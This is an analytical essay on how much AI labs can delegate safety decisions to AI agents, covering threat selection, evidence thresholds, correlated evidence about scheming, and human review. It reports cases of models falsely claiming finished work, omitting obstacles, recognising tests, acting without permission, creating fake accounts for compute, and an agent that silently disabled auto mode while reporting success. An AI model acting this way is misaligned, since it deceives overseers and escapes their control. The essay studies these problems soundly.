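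The gap may have affected which model Anthropic released. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later test designed to elicit biased reasoning, the released model averaged 4.1 on a 10-point scale where lower is better. A comparison version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8. If Anthropic had run a test like this before the release, it might have chosen differently.

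The same assessment also contains evidence that omissions can be less damaging than in the five-danger example. Biased reasoning had generally declined in Anthropic's models before anyone measured it closely, and the company attributes the decline to training changes made for other reasons. If work on the four tested dangers also removed half the risk from the fifth, the remaining risk would be 2 points instead of 3. But a lab can't count on this, because it can't measure a danger it hasn't thought of.

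People were in charge of these tests, so the failure isn't evidence that agents choose threat models worse than people do. People also leave out threats deliberately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer that left misalignment off its list of risk domains "because of its exploratory nature". The review scored the developer's framework 0% on open-ended red teaming to find unknown risks.

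### Measuring coverage

A lab might try to catch omissions by measuring how much of the danger its tests cover. The obvious measure is

coverage = threats tested / threats listed

This catches a threat someone listed and then forgot to test, but a threat nobody listed is missing from both the number tested and the number listed. In the example, a lab that never thought of the fifth danger would test four out of four and report 100% coverage.

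*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) takes a more systematic approach. Its method automatically lists scenarios where an AI agent's use of tools could lead to harm, then measures how many of them a set of tests covers. The scenarios involve only users with harmless or ambiguous intentions, so a high score wouldn't mean that the tests covered deliberate attacks. Whoever defines the space of scenarios has already partly chosen the threat models.

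Counting tests is easier but can mislead. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 tests contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. The variations show whether a result depends on small details, but they don't add new threats.

Tests can also be dropped for practical reasons. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started with the 181 seeds in Petri 2.0, removed 32, some because they triggered content filters or didn't work with a simplified version of the tool, and then randomly sampled 50 to save money. That was sensible in a study of realism. But if an agent shortened a safety audit the same way, some threats would go untested for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were, and the agent might report only that the model had passed 50 tests.

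Existing benchmarks also concentrate on familiar dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts them by how well people understand the risk. It classes 170 under verified risks that people already monitor, 33 under anticipated but poorly understood behaviors, and only two under entirely unforeseen ones. An agent that chose its threats by surveying this literature would inherit the imbalance.

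A more practical check is to test new kinds of scenarios and see whether they reveal new failures. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, mostly concerns a single kind of attack. When the researchers wrote extra scenarios by hand to test for a broader set of behaviors, the model also set up fake accounts to get free computing power. They think they are very unlikely to have found every relevant kind of bad behavior, and they are working on better ways to measure coverage. If each new batch of scenarios reveals new failures, the earlier tests were probably too narrow. A batch that reveals nothing new is weaker evidence that the tests were broad enough, since it may miss the same behaviors as earlier batches.

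### The case for delegating the search

The best argument for letting agents choose threats is that there are too many for people to check. An experiment on whether models rely on their written reasoning took Anthropic's researchers more than an afternoon to build by hand. Recreating it with Petri took about 15 minutes. Gupta and colleagues built benchmarks for four behaviors in a few days. A lab with such tools can test threats that nobody would have spent a week testing by hand.

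Testing for more dangers can reduce risk more than testing for each one better. In the five-danger example, the experts tested for four dangers, removed 90% of the risk from each, and left 3 points of risk. An agent that tested for all five would leave less if it removed more than 75% of the risk from each. At 80%, it would leave 2.4 points. So an agent that was worse than the experts at testing for each danger could still be an improvement if it thought of the one they missed.

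It is less clear that agents do think of such dangers. In 2025, Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying a human's idea. Models have improved a lot since then, and an automated pipeline wrote the 100 security exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues used. The researchers already knew about the July attack, however, and built the pipeline to look for similar attacks. Its success shows that agents can turn a known threat into many tests, but not that an agent would have listed that threat in June, before the attack.

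Agents can also help people notice behavior worth testing. Anthropic's researchers read transcripts generated by Petri's agents in which models reported their employers for wrongdoing, and found four factors that seemed to influence the decision. The researchers then chose what to test next, and their follow-up experiments showed that models sometimes tried to expose a company even for dumping clean water into the ocean.

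This suggests having agents add to a human list of threats instead of replacing it. If people and agents each had a 20% chance of missing a danger, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time. The true figure would be higher because the agents learned about AI risk from what people wrote, so their mistakes would overlap. Still, letting agents only add threats would prevent them from quietly removing one that people care about.

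Using an agent that can propose thousands of threats also means deciding which ones to leave out. Anthropic advises people who write seeds for Petri to brainstorm broadly, including behaviors that may matter only in future models, and then filter out ideas that are unlikely to produce an informative signal. It also suggests trying drafts on several models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily. An agent could apply this filter to thousands of drafts in a day. But a threat that only a much stronger model could carry out may produce no signal in any existing model, so the filter would tend to remove it unless someone had already decided to keep it.

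## Deciding when a safety problem counts as solved

Even a lab that has thought of every danger has to decide when its results are good enough to stop working on a problem. An AI agent can make that decision just by writing that the problem is fixed.

### The parts of the decision

Suppose a model sometimes claims to have finished work it never did. To call this problem solved, a lab needs a measure, such as the share of test tasks the model falsely claims to have finished, and a threshold, say 1%. Someone has to judge whether the evidence shows that the model is below the threshold. The lab also has to decide what happens once the problem counts as solved, such as releasing the model or moving researchers to another problem.

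People easily confuse meeting the threshold in a test with having enough evidence that the true rate meets it. A model that makes no false claims in 100 tasks has a measured rate of 0%, but a model with a true rate of 2% would get the same result about 13% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the lab would need about 300 tasks with no false claims, or about 460 to be 99% confident. An agent that stops at 100 tasks and reports that it has eliminated false claims has settled for much weaker evidence, and readers won't know this if they see only the 0%.

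The right threshold depends on the consequences. A 1% failure rate might be fine in a writing assistant whose users read everything it produces, but it would be worse in an agent that reports on safety experiments to people who rarely check. Moving staff to another problem attracts less attention than a release, but a mistaken move can go unnoticed for longer because nobody is left to collect the data that would reveal it.

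A rule for ending a search also doesn't determine whether the problem is solved. Chen and colleagues ended each run when time ran out or the scores stopped improving, and on sycophancy the best method still scored far from perfect. Stopping there was reasonable, but someone would still have to decide whether a model with the remaining sycophancy was acceptable, and for what use.

Labs sometimes decide informally whether a safety problem is solved. Bowkis and colleagues note that an overall safety assessment could rest implicitly on a survey of research staff. Each person surveyed would then apply their own threshold without having to write it down.

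### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Philosophers of science have argued about such thresholds since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists make value judgments in their role as scientists. Their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

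Opponents of this conclusion had already granted that values affect which problems scientists choose. They thought this choice came before science proper, which could then proceed without values. A lab that picks the problems itself and delegates everything else to AI relies on a similar division. If Rudner is right, the lab has still delegated value judgments, because the agent has to decide when to accept a result.

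Statistical conventions can hide these judgments. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the three significance levels then in common use (5%, 1% and 0.3%). An agent that tests at the 5% level because most papers do has adopted a standard that nobody chose with AI safety in mind. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question in that form.

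Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A single hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and a mistake may be minor in one and disastrous in another, so no single threshold for acceptance would suit them all. This applies well to AI development, where the same finding about a model's honesty might inform decisions about using the model inside the company, selling it to the public and letting it do safety research. Each of these decisions could call for a different level of confidence.

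Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that determining that a hypothesis has probability *p* means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*, which also requires a value judgment. This seems weak as a claim about belief, since someone can be 70% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. It is more convincing about written reports, because someone has to decide that an estimate is good enough to include, and more checking might have changed it.

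Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion, partly by examining the form scientists' reports have to take. Suppose an AI's evidence supports any estimate from 0.5% to 3%, but the lab's risk report allows only one number. Reporting 0.5% risks false reassurance, and reporting 3% risks needless delay. The AI could report the whole range, but if the lab's threshold is 1%, someone then has to decide what to do with a range that includes it.

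### What a release rule leaves to people

Jeffrey's position suggests an attractive way to divide the work. The AI reports the probability *p* that a model is scheming, and people apply a rule:

release if p × L < C

The rule is to release a model when p, the probability that it is scheming, is below C/L, where L is the loss from releasing a scheming model and C is the loss from delay. A lab that thinks L is 100 times C has a threshold of 1%, and a lab that thinks L is 10,000 times C has a threshold of 0.01%. If an AI reports a probability of 0.5% to both labs, only the first will release.

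So the rule leaves people to decide how bad the loss would be compared with the delay, an important question on which an AI has no special authority. But L and C also depend on facts, such as how soon people would catch a scheming model, and a lab that delegates research will probably rely on AI for many of those facts.

The rule also relies on the simplifying assumption that delay removes the danger. If waiting only lowers the probability from p to r, the lab should compare the cost of delay with the risk that waiting removes:

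release if (p − r) × L < C

Suppose p is 2.5%, three more months of work would lower it to 2%, and the loss is 100 times the harm from the delay. Under the simple rule, the lab should wait, because the expected loss is 2.5 times the harm from the delay. Under the revised rule, it should release, because waiting would reduce the expected loss by only half the harm from the delay. An AI that is pessimistic about alignment research could therefore cause a release without changing its estimate of the present risk.

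Some people would reject the revised rule here because it permits the release of a model with a one in 40 chance of scheming, just because waiting wouldn't help much. They might set an absolute limit on p, or insist on a longer delay or a different research plan. That choice is also for people to make, but they can make it only if they know how the recommendation came about.

### Choices made before the final number

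Jeffrey's reply works best if the probability given to the decision-maker contains no value judgments. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that it often does contain them. Inductive risk is the risk of error in drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence. Scientists run this risk when they choose a method, characterize data and interpret results, as well as when they accept a hypothesis. Douglas argues that wherever such an error could harm people, scientists should take that harm into account.

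Douglas's examples come from studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead regulators to be too strict, while counting them as harmless may lead regulators to be too lax. Pathologists make this choice before a statistician calculates the cancer rate, so the rate already reflects it.

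An agent that reads transcripts faces the same difficulty. Suppose it reviews 1,000 conversations and finds five clear lies and 15 ambiguous cases, such as a model that says it "ran the tests" after running half of them. The rate of deception is 0.5% if the agent counts only the clear lies and 2% if it counts all 20 cases, so with a threshold of 1%, the model passes only if the ambiguous cases are left out. Deciding whether to count them requires some view of whether it would be worse to miss deception or to count honest errors as deception.

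In this example the agent should report both rates, as Jeffrey's defenders could argue, and a good lab would ask for that. But a study contains many such choices. Ten choices with two reasonable options each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible analyses. Nobody can read them all, so the agent has to summarize. When it leaves out how a choice changes the results, it makes that choice for the reader.

Philosophers still disagree about how widely the argument from inductive risk applies. Brian MacGillivray rejects it, at least for risk assessment, and defends the ideal of value-free science. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but that scientific inquiry still involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve. Their view seems right for the ambiguous transcripts. A more precise definition of deception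 would make the count reproducible, but whoever chose the definition would still have to weigh the same two errors.

### Ten favorable papers

A probability can also depend on choices that have little to do with values. Suppose a lab starts with a 20% chance that its next model is scheming, and its agents then write ten papers that all come out favorable. Each paper would certainly be favorable if the model were safe, and would be favorable half the time if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, a scheming model would get ten favorable results only once in 1,024 tries. By Bayes's rule, the remaining probability of scheming is

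0.2 × (1/2)¹⁰ / [0.2 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.8] ≈ 0.02%

Now suppose all ten papers depend on one assumption, for example that the model can't tell it is in a test. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, a scheming model will behave well in every test. The chance that a scheming model gets ten favorable papers is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 10.1%. The remaining probability of scheming is

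0.2 × 0.101 / [0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8] ≈ 2.5%

The second estimate is about 100 times the first, although the papers report the same results in both cases. With a 1% threshold, a lab that treats the papers as independent will release the model, while a lab that allows for the shared assumption will wait.

The result depends heavily on how much doubt the assumption deserves.

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Remaining probability of scheming | Decision with a 1% threshold |
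|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02% | Release |
| 1% | 0.3% | Release |
| 5% | 1.3% | Wait |
| 10% | 2.5% | Wait |
| 20% | 4.8% | Wait |

The release decision changes when the chance that the assumption is false is about 4%. Few people could say whether an assumption about a new model's behavior has a 3% or a 5% chance of being false, so an agent that writes down either number in effect decides whether to release the model. The starting probability matters too. Someone who began at 5% instead of 20% would end up at about 0.5%, even with a 10% chance that the assumption is false.

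More papers that share the assumption would barely help. After 100 favorable ones, the remaining probability is still 2.4%. But if five of the original ten papers relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, the probability would fall to 0.4%. Testing the shared assumption directly could also be more useful than 90 further papers. A lab that measures progress by counting favorable results would miss this, and it would get the most false confidence from the agents that produced the most papers.

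Whether the correlation affects the release decision depends on how bad someone thinks the loss would be compared with delay. Under the simple release rule, someone who thinks it is less than about 41 times as bad would release the model at either estimate, and someone who thinks it is more than about 4,100 times as bad would wait at either. For everyone in between, whoever judges the correlation determines the decision.

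Jeffrey could accept this whole example. Whether the model can recognize tests is a question of fact, and an agent that treats the papers as independent has made a mistake about the evidence, not a value judgment. But a factual judgment can determine whether a model is released just as a value judgment can, so the agent can still make a strategic decision in people's place without choosing the threshold.

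### Why nobody may notice the error

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish errors in individual pieces of research from errors in combining the pieces. In the ten-paper example, every result could be true and every experiment well designed. A reviewer could check each paper separately, find nothing wrong, and still approve a safety assessment that understated the risk by a factor of 100.

Some correlations between papers are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others are harder to find because they come from the agents' shared weights and training, from biases that human reviewers share, or from a theory so widely accepted that nobody lists it as an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated.

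Suppose papers A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and paper C is wrong exactly when A and B are both wrong or both right. Any two of the papers are then independent, so checking every pair would find no correlation. But all three are wrong 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for three fully independent papers. Real research won't follow such a neat pattern, but the example shows why checking pairs isn't enough.

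The dependence can also change from one model to the next. Many papers might set aside gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training to influence what it becomes. That could be reasonable for a model that can't do it, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the next model can, all of those papers fail together. An estimate of the correlation based on earlier models would then be out of date just when the lab needed it.

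A lab could try to avoid the problem by basing its assessment on a few key papers. This makes the correlations simpler, but Bowkis and colleagues note that if an agent picks the papers, the lab is trusting the agent's judgment about which ones matter instead of solving the original problem. They also suggest having an agent periodically produce a few new pieces of research that capture what a large body of work has found. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new pieces alone, and more accurate predictions would indicate a better summary. People would have less to read, but if the original conclusions were flawed, a summary that let the agent predict them perfectly would preserve the flaws.

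Methods from other fields might help. Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, have proposed drawing the dependencies as a network that links each conclusion to the evidence and assumptions behind it. A person could then see that ten results all depend on one claim about the model's ability to recognize tests. An agent could also report the probability conditionally, as 0.02% if the assumption holds and 20% if it fails, and leave people to judge how likely it is to fail. This would return much of the decision to people, but both methods cover only the assumptions that someone has identified.

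A lab can't easily correct these mistakes from experience. If each model it released had a 2.5% chance of scheming, it would need about 120 models in a row without a schemer to reject that figure at the usual 5% level. Ten models without a schemer would be unsurprising whether the true probability was 2.5% or 0.02%, and the lab would also have to be sure that none of the ten was scheming undetected. So when an AI reports 0.02%, the lab can check the arithmetic and question the assumptions, but it has no track record to check such estimates against.

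### The August paper's two titles

A claim of success can change considerably while the results stay the same, as happened with Anthropic's August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures. Anthropic first released the paper as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but a later version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to describe and measure.

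The limit was already in the first version's abstract, which ended by suggesting that automation might soon be practical for "well-characterized failures". But many people read only a title, and the two titles could lead to different decisions. A manager who believed from the first title that agents reliably fix alignment failures might move people off alignment training altogether. The later title would give the same manager reason to assign those people to failures that nobody can measure yet.

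Chen and colleagues made other changes to the abstract in the same direction. They first described the agents' methods as "preserving general capability" and later as "largely preserving" it, which better fits the drop in instruction-following scores. They also specified that the human researchers submitted "one-shot" methods, which makes it clearer that those researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

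The most revealing change is in who decides whether a fix works. According to the first version, the work was comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the later version, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment" determine this. The new wording is more accurate because it allows for people having set the criteria. A benchmark returns a score, and someone has to decide, in advance or afterwards, what score makes a method a fix.

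In the first version's results, the number of failures that count as solved depends heavily on that decision. The best method for each of the ten failures made some progress toward a perfect score, so if any progress counts as success, the agents succeeded on all ten. If success means covering at least half the distance, they succeeded on six, and if it means covering at least 90%, they succeeded only on reward hacking. Each threshold could be sensible for some purpose. Any progress may be enough to show that agents can do useful alignment research, but a company about to deploy a model would probably want much more.

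No threshold on these benchmarks would show how long a fix lasts. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A lab might well do such training after marking a failure as solved, and it could bring the failure back. Whoever decides that the problem is solved therefore also has to decide when the lab should test for it again.

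The experiment included a partial safeguard against agents inflating their claims after seeing the results. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper on its method, with a title, a motivation and a description of the data, but no results. The system published this text unchanged alongside the score, so the agent couldn't invent a better rationale afterwards. A lab could extend this by having people write down the threshold and its consequence before agents start work. That would stop an agent from choosing a convenient threshold later, but someone would still have to judge whether the evidence was good enough and what to claim about ten failures as a group.

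### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

People do sometimes apply a safety threshold even when it means giving up a planned release. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

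Jain described the decision as a trade-off. A model that asks permission too rarely will exceed its instructions, and one that gives up whenever it meets difficulty is "lazy". GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than the model before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gained 10 points on a test of persistence and lost 5 on a test of staying within its instructions. Its average score rises by 2.5 points if the tests are weighted equally, but falls by 1.25 points if staying within instructions counts three times as much. An agent told to raise the average would pursue whatever trade-off the weights implied, and the person who set the weights might not have thought of them as a release decision.

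At OpenAI, people judged the trade-off and decided that the model fell short. This is good evidence that a developer can keep the final decision and use it against its own commercial interest. But this case was easier than the ten favorable papers because the tests had found a problem, which gives people a reason to stop and look more closely. An overconfident assessment may get less scrutiny than a worrying one, because people have a reason to proceed when tests find nothing.

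A decision about release also doesn't settle every use of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. By Jeffrey's reasoning, the same evidence can be enough for one of these and not for another. The decision about internal deployment may matter more for automated alignment research, since a model can help develop its successor without ever being released.

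OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after abandoning GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's safety report, which found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6.1 had a similar problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite this regression, so it evidently didn't require a new model to do at least as well on every test, and people had to judge which regressions were small enough to accept.

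OpenAI also had to judge what it meant that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had similar scores, given that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and therefore reads similar scores as a sign that safety has worsened. That may be too pessimistic, since recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. But if recognizing tests did improve GPT-6.2 Astra's behavior on many of them, the tests' agreement would be much weaker evidence than it looked, and OpenAI would have needed to estimate that effect before it could say how safe the model was.

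## Whether human approval takes the decision back

A lab could reply that its agents only make proposals, and nothing happens until a person approves one. If an agent defines deception too narrowly or leaves out a threat, the reviewer can send the work back. On this view, people still make every decision, and delegating the labor only requires them to read the proposals.

A veto is worth having, and OpenAI used one when it abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But a veto gives reviewers control over a choice only if they know enough to object to it and have a better alternative if they reject it. Economists and political scientists have worked out what happens when either condition fails.

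### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and they often approve the divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

In the model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike until someone studies them. The principal learns what each project would yield with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the best project and can ignore the agent's recommendation. If only the agent is informed, the principal does best to approve whatever the agent recommends, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The agent therefore has real authority with probability

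(1 − E)e

even though the principal can overrule it at any time.

As an invented example, suppose E is 0.15 for a human reviewer and e is 0.9 for an AI agent. The agent effectively decides in 0.85 × 0.9, or about 77%, of cases. The reviewer decides in 15%, and in the rest neither knows enough to go ahead. Now suppose the lab runs more agents and they produce ten times as many proposals, while the hours of review stay the same. If the reviewer's understanding falls in proportion, E drops to 0.015 and the agents effectively decide in about 89% of cases.

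That change looks modest only because the agent's share was already high. Out of 100 proposals, the reviewer decided 15 and the agent about 77. Out of 1,000, the reviewer still decides 15 and the agents about 887.

Losing control in this way isn't necessarily bad. Aghion and Tirole use a number α for how well the agent's favorite project serves the principal, where 1 means as well as the principal's own favorite. As a share of the best possible result, the principal can then expect

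E + (1 − E)eα

With α at 0.95, the reviewer gets 88% of the best result before the large increase in proposals and 86% after it. That small loss is well worth ten times as many projects. With α at 0.5, the figures are 53% and 46%, and the lab still comes out ahead in total. But this result assumes that the agent's favorite project always does the principal some good. Alignment research can't rely on that assumption, because a mistaken safety assessment can be worse than none.

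According to a footnote in the paper, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent supplies verifiable information that rules out harmful projects. So a reviewer who knows too little to choose can still use the veto to demand evidence, as long as they can check it.

Aghion and Tirole also find that a well-run organization always overloads its managers somewhat, because subordinates take more initiative when they expect to be overruled less often. This argument hardly applies to AI agents, which presumably work just as hard on the next task however often people overrule them. A lab that overloads its reviewers therefore gets more output but not more initiative. In the model, urgency also leads a principal to investigate less and rubber-stamp more.

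### Who writes the options

Even a perfectly informed reviewer can lose control of a decision if someone else writes the options. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) consider an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect. The official wants as much money as possible and knows what the voters want, so he or she proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback. The official can get more money when the fallback is worse for voters.

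Suppose a reviewer wants to spend 50% of a lab's compute on research whose results are hard to measure. The default is 20%, and the only alternative is whatever an agent proposes. If the reviewer dislikes spending too much and too little equally, the default is 30 points from the ideal, so the reviewer will accept anything up to 80%. With a default of 45%, the reviewer would refuse anything above 55%. In both cases, the reviewer fully understands the proposal and approves it willingly.

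An agent that leans toward easily measured work can, even more simply, propose no change, which leaves the share at 20%. This is probably the more realistic danger, since agents readily make progress on tasks with a score. An approval rule can't prevent it because there is no proposal to reject.

None of this requires the agent to be manipulative. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a superintendent may sincerely believe more spending is good for the community. An agent that offers the three plans it honestly considers best narrows the choice in the same way.

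Repeated proposals can give the proposer still more power. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a proposer who makes a series of offers, each based on the outcome of the last vote. Under a condition that holds in many resource-division problems, the proposer gets its favorite outcome regardless of the original default. The result applies to groups of voters. A single reviewer with steady preferences would accept only changes they preferred to the current plan, but a committee that divides compute among research directions is much like the legislature.

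Unlike the voters, reviewers can write a proposal themselves, but they might not do so. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* is a research agenda on how people can follow and direct research by autonomous agents. Its author admits to a habit of accepting one of the next directions an agent offers after an experiment instead of typing a different one, and suggests moving the "Do something different" box from the bottom of the list to the top. That might help, but a reviewer who uses the box still needs to know what to type.

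### How well people review agents' work

Nobody seems to have measured E for strategic choices in alignment research. The closest evidence comes from Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), whose system, *DiscoveryAgent*, runs long scientific investigations. They had it write a paper about its work on predicting the effects of protein mutations, then planted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight people each had an hour to find the errors.

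The four who had only the paper and the code found one planted error between them. The other four could also question an "audit agent", an AI with access to the full research record, and found an average of 3.5 each. So even the better-equipped group missed about nine errors in ten. Eight people is a tiny sample and an hour is not long, but the invented figure of 15% doesn't look pessimistic beside these results. The planted errors were also easier to catch in one respect, because something in the record contradicted them, which isn't true of a strategic choice such as a narrow definition of deception.

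Reviewers miss many errors in human work too. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only modestly. Reviewers of AI research start with the same limitations and have far more to read.

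Researchers who work with agents every day describe the same difficulty. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* reports that its author and others the author has talked to already have trouble managing "just a handful of agents" and don't always notice when one cheats. In one case, the author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for ways to subvert its own auto mode, a setting meant to reduce permission requests. The agent reported a success, and the author asked it to refine the attack. The author discovered only several turns later that the agent had simply switched auto mode off, although this had been in the conversation all along, in a wall of text.

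People catch these choices when they pay close attention. A commenter on the agenda, who uses agents for interpretability research, reports having to steer them back to the project's own tools about a quarter of the time because they revert to the field's standard techniques. A reviewer who didn't know the project well would probably have approved that choice of method.

Frequent approval also becomes a habit. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who saw a prompt about an action that went beyond the agent's task approved it 40% to 67% of the time, depending on the permission system. Those prompts named the action, but a research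 choice may never appear in a prompt.

A high approval rate doesn't always mean people have stopped paying attention, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They may be saving their attention for the actions that matter. Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who do this deliberately, and distinguish it from rubber-stamping. In the example with ten times as many proposals, the reviewer could keep E at 0.15 for the most important tenth and ignore the rest, without working any longer. But somebody has to pick out that tenth, and if agents do it, they decide which decisions people see.

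AI reviewers can make up some of the shortfall, especially when they see more than the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used a language model to look for methodological faults in the work of two automated research systems. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the papers, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

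*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents reviewing 72 student projects reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context, which are closer to the choices at issue here. Human experts may be better at catching these. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compares experts' criticisms of two agent-run projects with the agents' own reviews. On one project, both objected to a broad conclusion drawn from limited experiments. On the other, the expert mainly objected that it was unclear why the subject mattered, while the agent's review dealt with which claims the results could support.

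### The track record of ordinary science

Peer reviewers miss most major errors, yet physics and biology have made enormous progress. Carlsmith takes this progress as a reason for optimism. In his view, people evaluate such sciences fairly well because they can rely on experiments and formal methods like mathematical proof rather than opinion alone. Much alignment research is also experimental, so people should be able to evaluate it about as well.

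This is a good answer to the review studies. A reviewer is rarely the last safeguard against an error in a paper, since a later experiment may fail and reveal it. Carlsmith adds that companies want to automate many other fields where good work is hard to recognize, so they have a commercial reason to improve evaluation in general. And if agents could safely do the experimental part of alignment research, they could run many more tests of the methods people use to supervise AI.

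But he doesn't extend this confidence to conceptual work, which he takes to include developing threat models, overall strategies and safety cases. His argument therefore gives much more reason to rely on human approval of an experiment's result than on approval of the decision to run the experiment or to treat its result as solving a problem.

Carlsmith might reply that people can do the conceptual part themselves. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI able to do alignment research at expert level won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is right, there may be few enough conceptual choices for people to handle, but they would still have to notice which ones the agents had already made during an experiment.

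Science also corrects itself slowly. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper about publication bias, points out that failed replications, disagreement and retractions take time, while an AI system can test thousands of hypotheses before any of that happens. AI agents could also speed up replication, so correction might keep pace if a lab assigned enough agents to replicating results. They would be less help with a mistake that only a more capable model would reveal.

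Another defense of human review lowers the standard reviewers have to meet. The essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* argues that people can guide an agent without knowing the right answers, as long as they can recognize when it is improving its beliefs in a sensible way. A reviewer who couldn't tell whether an agent had picked the right threat model might still be able to tell whether it had considered the alternatives seriously.

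That seems right about some choices, and it requires less of the reviewer than Aghion and Tirole's model does. The essay concedes that it works only if the agents aren't badly misaligned to begin with. One commenter objected that the real worry is subtly bad research that is hard to tell from good work, and an agent's reasoning could be flawed in the same way. The reviewer also needs an accurate record of how the agent reached its choice, which a finished paper seldom provides.

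### Records and rules that return choices to people

Labs can make agents' choices easier to see. Anthropic did some of this in its August experiment by having agents describe their methods before training. An AI monitor compared each description with the code and rejected the method if the code did something materially different, or if the description left out an important detail such as how the agent had built its training data.

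Each agent ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up only its top choice, so a reader can find out what the agent chose to do and why, but not what else it considered. The description also takes the benchmarks as given, so it doesn't help a reader judge whether they were the right ones.

A log of rejected options would fill part of that gap. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* calls for researchers to be able to see which paths an agent has explored, which were dead ends, and which it left alone and why. For example, the log of the earlier agent that had to reduce deception might record that it considered counting false claims of finished work, but dropped the idea because such claims were harder to score. A manager who read this could quickly reverse the decision, but might never think of the idea without the log.

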